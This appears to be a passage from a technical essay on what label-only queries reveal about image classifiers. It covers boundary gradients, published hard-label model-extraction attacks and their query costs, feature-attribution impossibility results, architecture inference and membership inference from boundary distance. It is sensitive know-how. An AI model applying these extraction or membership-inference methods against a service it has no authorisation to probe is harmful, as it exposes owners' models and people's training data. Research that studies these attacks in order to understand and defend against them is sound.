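Labels cannot show how confident a classifier is. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. The probabilities do change. If a two-class classifier's top score leads by 1, softmax gives that class a probability of 73 per cent. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the probability to 99.995 per cent.

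Adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the labels unchanged. For example, subtracting the "cat" score from every score, including itself, makes the "cat" score zero for all images. A gradient map of the "cat" score is then blank, although the network still returns the same labels and probabilities.

Networks with different architectures can also return the same labels. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, an engineer can insert an extra layer that computes ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) for each value z, then subtracts the second from the first to recover z. The new network is deeper but computes the same scores. A service that accepts only 8-bit images could in principle replace its network with an enormous table that lists the label of every image. The table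 would have no intermediate features, but users could not detect the replacement from the labels they receive.

### What the boundary determines

Labels do determine some things about the scores. Let m be the margin of a two-class classifier, and multiply it by a function c that is positive for every image. The margin keeps its sign, so all the labels stay the same. By the product rule, the gradient of the new margin is

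c × (gradient of m) + m × (gradient of c).

On the decision boundary m is zero, so the second term vanishes and the new gradient is a positive multiple of the old one. Labels therefore determine the gradient's direction at a boundary point but not its length. At the original image m is not zero, and the second term can point anywhere.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier sections has the margin 10 − 3a − 4b, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. The table shows this margin multiplied by four functions and gives u, the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

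| Margin multiplied by | u at the image | u at the nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| e^(0.4b) | (3, 0) | (5.7, 7.6) |
| e^(0.3a + 0.4b) | (0, 0) | (8.2, 10.9) |
| e^(0.6a + 0.8b) | (−3, −4) | (22.2, 29.6) |

All four classifiers return the same label for every image, and their gradients all point the same way at the boundary. But at the original image, the second classifier does not respond to small changes in the second pixel, the third responds to neither pixel, and the fourth responds in the opposite direction to the first classifier.

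Labels reveal slightly more at points where three classes tie. In the earlier example with "cat", "dog" and "bus", the gradient of "dog" minus "cat" was (−3, 0) and that of "bus" minus "cat" was (0, −3). The gradient of "dog" minus "bus" is the first minus the second, (−3, 3), which lies on the diagonal only because they have equal lengths. If the second were (0, −6), the boundary between "dog" and "bus" would have a different slope. The directions of the three boundaries at such a point therefore determine the relative lengths of the gradients, but not their overall scale.

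Smaller steps or more precise queries do not help close to the original image, because every query there returns the original label. SeRI's weights therefore describe the classifier at the boundary rather than at the image.

This limits a claim by Liu and colleagues, who argue that searches such as RayS implicitly approximate the sign of the true loss gradient. The fast gradient sign method, an attack with full access, computes this gradient at the original image. Liu and colleagues prove that one of many random sign vectors will be close to the gradient, but their theorem holds for any fixed direction. The search uses labels to choose which vector to keep, so it favours vectors close to the gradient at the boundary. For the last classifier in the table, a label-only search would brighten both pixels, while the gradient method would darken both. Liu and colleagues measured some agreement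 between the two methods in trained networks, but labels alone cannot confirm it for a particular model.

### Recovering parameters when the type of model is known

The strongest evidence that labels reveal a model's internals comes from attacks in which the user already knows the type of model and can therefore rule out most of the alternatives.

The simplest case is a linear classifier. Lowd and Meek introduced the first adversarial reverse-engineering attack in 2005, according to Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. A two-class linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient's direction at the boundary is also its direction at the image. In the two-pixel example, the label changes after moving 10/3 along the first pixel or 10/4 along the second. If the boundary is known to be straight, these two points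 fix it as 3a + 4b = 10, which gives every parameter up to a common positive factor. For an image with 150,528 entries, measuring each entry this way with ten queries would take about 1.5 million queries.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its scores change linearly with the input until a hidden neuron switches between active and inactive. The decision boundary is therefore made of flat pieces, with bends where a neuron switches. The attacker can find these bends from labels, without observing the neurons. In a two-pixel image, for example, a first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, and two bends on that line determine it. The line gives the neuron's weights up to a constant factor. The attacker must still find out on which side of the line the neuron is active, and then repeat the process for deeper layers.

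Researchers had described label-only access as a defence against this kind of recovery. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to recover ReLU networks from labels, up to a positive factor. Their attack's computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so they tested it on networks with at most four hidden neurons.

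In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial. They demonstrated the main steps on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, usually recovering weights to 18 or more bits of precision. However, they computed gradients from inside the model instead of measuring them with queries, and they attacked each layer assuming they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which they estimated at weeks for a simple implementation.

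Attacks in 2026 did more of these steps with labels alone. The table gives the number of queries in experiments that did not use the model's internals.

| Work | Network | Parameters | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024 | 32 inputs, two hidden layers of 2 neurons, untrained | 75 | 160,000–190,000 | Same label on all random test inputs |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024 | 25,120 inputs, one hidden layer of 4 neurons, untrained | 100,489 | 90–107 million | Same label on at least 99.98% |
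| Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026 | 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained | 17,290 | 21 million to 4.9 billion per layer | Weights of two layers and 26 neurons of the third, without their signs |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 2,572 in the convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | Both convolutional layers |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% or more |
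| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained | 14,090 | 106 billion | Same label on 99.7% or more |

Ito and colleagues were the first to recover trained deep ReLU networks from start to finish using only labels. The four networks classified handwritten digits or items of clothing, and in each one the attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The researchers compared the copies with the originals on random Gaussian inputs, so the agreement percentages do not show how often the two agree on pictures of digits or clothing.

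Carlini and colleagues also added a label-only demonstration to a later version of their paper. Ito and colleagues caution that the demonstration targets an artificial network with specially constructed weights, which make the neurons' signs much easier to recover. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes another way to recover the signs in polynomial time, using the directions of the boundary's flat pieces.

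### What the recovery attacks assume

The attacks by Ito and colleagues and by Chen, Dong and colleagues work only if the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit any list of numbers, including values that no image could contain. The 2024 attack also requires a network with a single output.

Both also need very precise arithmetic. Chen, Dong and colleagues located boundary points to within between 10^−12 and 10^−16, whereas neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. On one network with 8,201 parameters, improving the precision from 10^−12 to 10^−14 reduced the largest error in any parameter by a factor of about 160 and took only 14 per cent more queries. But a service that rounds every input to 8 bits would erase the differences the attack measures.

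In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo show that a neuron that is always active can make the attack by Carlini and colleagues fail. Such a neuron never switches, so it behaves like part of a linear layer and leaves no bends to find. Ito and colleagues propose combining its weights with those of the next layer. The resulting copy behaves like the original as long as the neurons treated as always active stay active and those treated as inactive stay inactive. If there are ten such neurons and each departs from its usual state on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs, the copy matches the original on at least 99 per cent of inputs.

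Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack cannot recover a neuron that plays no part in shaping the decision boundary. Such neurons can change the gradient at the original image. For the two-pixel classifier, let s = 3a + 4b, so that the margin is 10 − s, and add

ReLU(s + 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 3).

This sum rises from zero at s = −1 to 2 at s = 1, falls back to zero at s = 3, and is zero everywhere else. The boundary is still at s = 10 and every label is unchanged, but the margin is now flat around the original image, so a gradient map there would be blank. Labels therefore do not always determine the gradient at the image, even when the model is known to be a ReLU network, though Carlini and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in normally trained networks.

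### Comparison with one map

Making a sensitivity map with 2,000 queries falls far short of recovering a network. Even the 75-parameter network took about 80 times as many queries to recover, and the smaller trained network in Ito and colleagues' experiments took over 2.6 million times as many. That network's 13,546 parameters take up about 217,000 bits at 16 bits each, but 2,000 labels from a ten-class classifier can provide at most about 6,600 bits.

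More SeRI queries would not reveal what the recovery attacks reveal about a network. Those attacks collect and compare bends from many parts of the input space, while SeRI follows rays from a single photograph and does not look for bends. Two networks that give the same labels along those rays produce the same map, even if they label most other photographs differently.

The recovery attacks show that a long, precise series of label queries can determine the parameters of some small networks, up to changes that don't affect the labels. They are not evidence that a heatmap drawn from a few thousand labels contains even an approximate version of those parameters.

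### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Some ways of explaining a model can fail even with full access. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that assign a number to each input feature, such as a pixel. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for a chosen baseline, such as a black image.
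- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the number for a feature depends only on that feature's own function.

Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks of reasonable complexity, the theorem shows that a user cannot in general use such a method's numbers to predict, better than random guessing, how the model responds when a feature changes near its current value. A positive number does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero does not imply that the feature has no effect.

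Two models with a single feature show the problem. In both, the feature's baseline is 0 and its current value is 1. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 1.5 at a feature value of 0.75 and then falls to 1. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for both, but increasing the feature slightly from its current value raises the first output and lowers the second.

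The theorem does not apply directly to SeRI, because SeRI's weights are neither complete nor linear. They do not add up to a difference in scores, which a label-only user cannot see, and the fixed total length makes each weight depend on the other pixels. Plain gradients are not complete either, and Bilodeau and colleagues regard them as reliable for questions about infinitely small changes.

Label-only maps have a similar limitation for a simpler reason. Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly brightening a pixel lowers the margin at the original image. The correct answer is "yes" for the first classifier in the table of multiplied margins and "no" for the last, but their maps are identical. A rule for reading maps that gives "yes" with probability h is therefore right with probability h for the first classifier and 1 − h for the last. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would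 for a guess made without the map. Extra maps do not help, because they are also identical for the two classifiers.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. The masking tests described earlier follow this advice to answer questions about labels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, no ranking of them meant to hold for more than one model can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, relies on the fact that models with similar performance can rank correlated features differently. A map can still be faithful to the model it came from, but it may not hold for a retrained version.

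### Whether a map identifies the architecture

Shi and colleagues found that sensitivity varied more across the image for a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer than for a ResNet. A map could therefore be evidence for one architecture over another, but it cannot prove which architecture produced it, because networks with different architectures can give identical labels.

To make that judgement, a user would need maps from many models of each type, trained on the same data and attacked in the same way. The maps would have to differ more between architectures than between retrained copies of one architecture. The amount of noise needed to change the label is a poor guide to architecture. Shi and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, and found that the median starting noise ranged from 2.5 to 10.3. A difference of that size between a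 convolutional network and a transformer would be weak evidence of their type.

The bends in the boundary are more promising, at least for fully connected ReLU networks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, along with the parameters. They guess the width of a layer, run part of the recovery attack, and check for patterns that appear only when the guess is right. Their attack needs the network's raw scores, but they report that Carlini and colleagues have outlined how labels might reveal the same information. An attacker would count the separate neurons whose bends appear in each layer, then check whether any bends remain unexplained.

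Such a method would still miss neurons that are never active and layers that pass their input through unchanged. It also assumes a fully connected ReLU network, so it would not reveal whether an unknown classifier is a transformer or a convolutional network.

### Boundary distance and training data

Labels can also provide some evidence about a model's training data. Training tends to increase the margin on the training images, and a larger margin often means a longer distance to the boundary. An unusually long distance is therefore weak evidence that an image was in the training set. Easy images can also be far from the boundary, so the user has to compare the image's distance with the distances of similar images known not to be in the set. SeRI can help by finding a direction with a shorter distance, which is closer to the true minimum. The heatmap doesn't help, because its weights show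 only how noise is divided among regions, and the same division can occur at any distance from the boundary.
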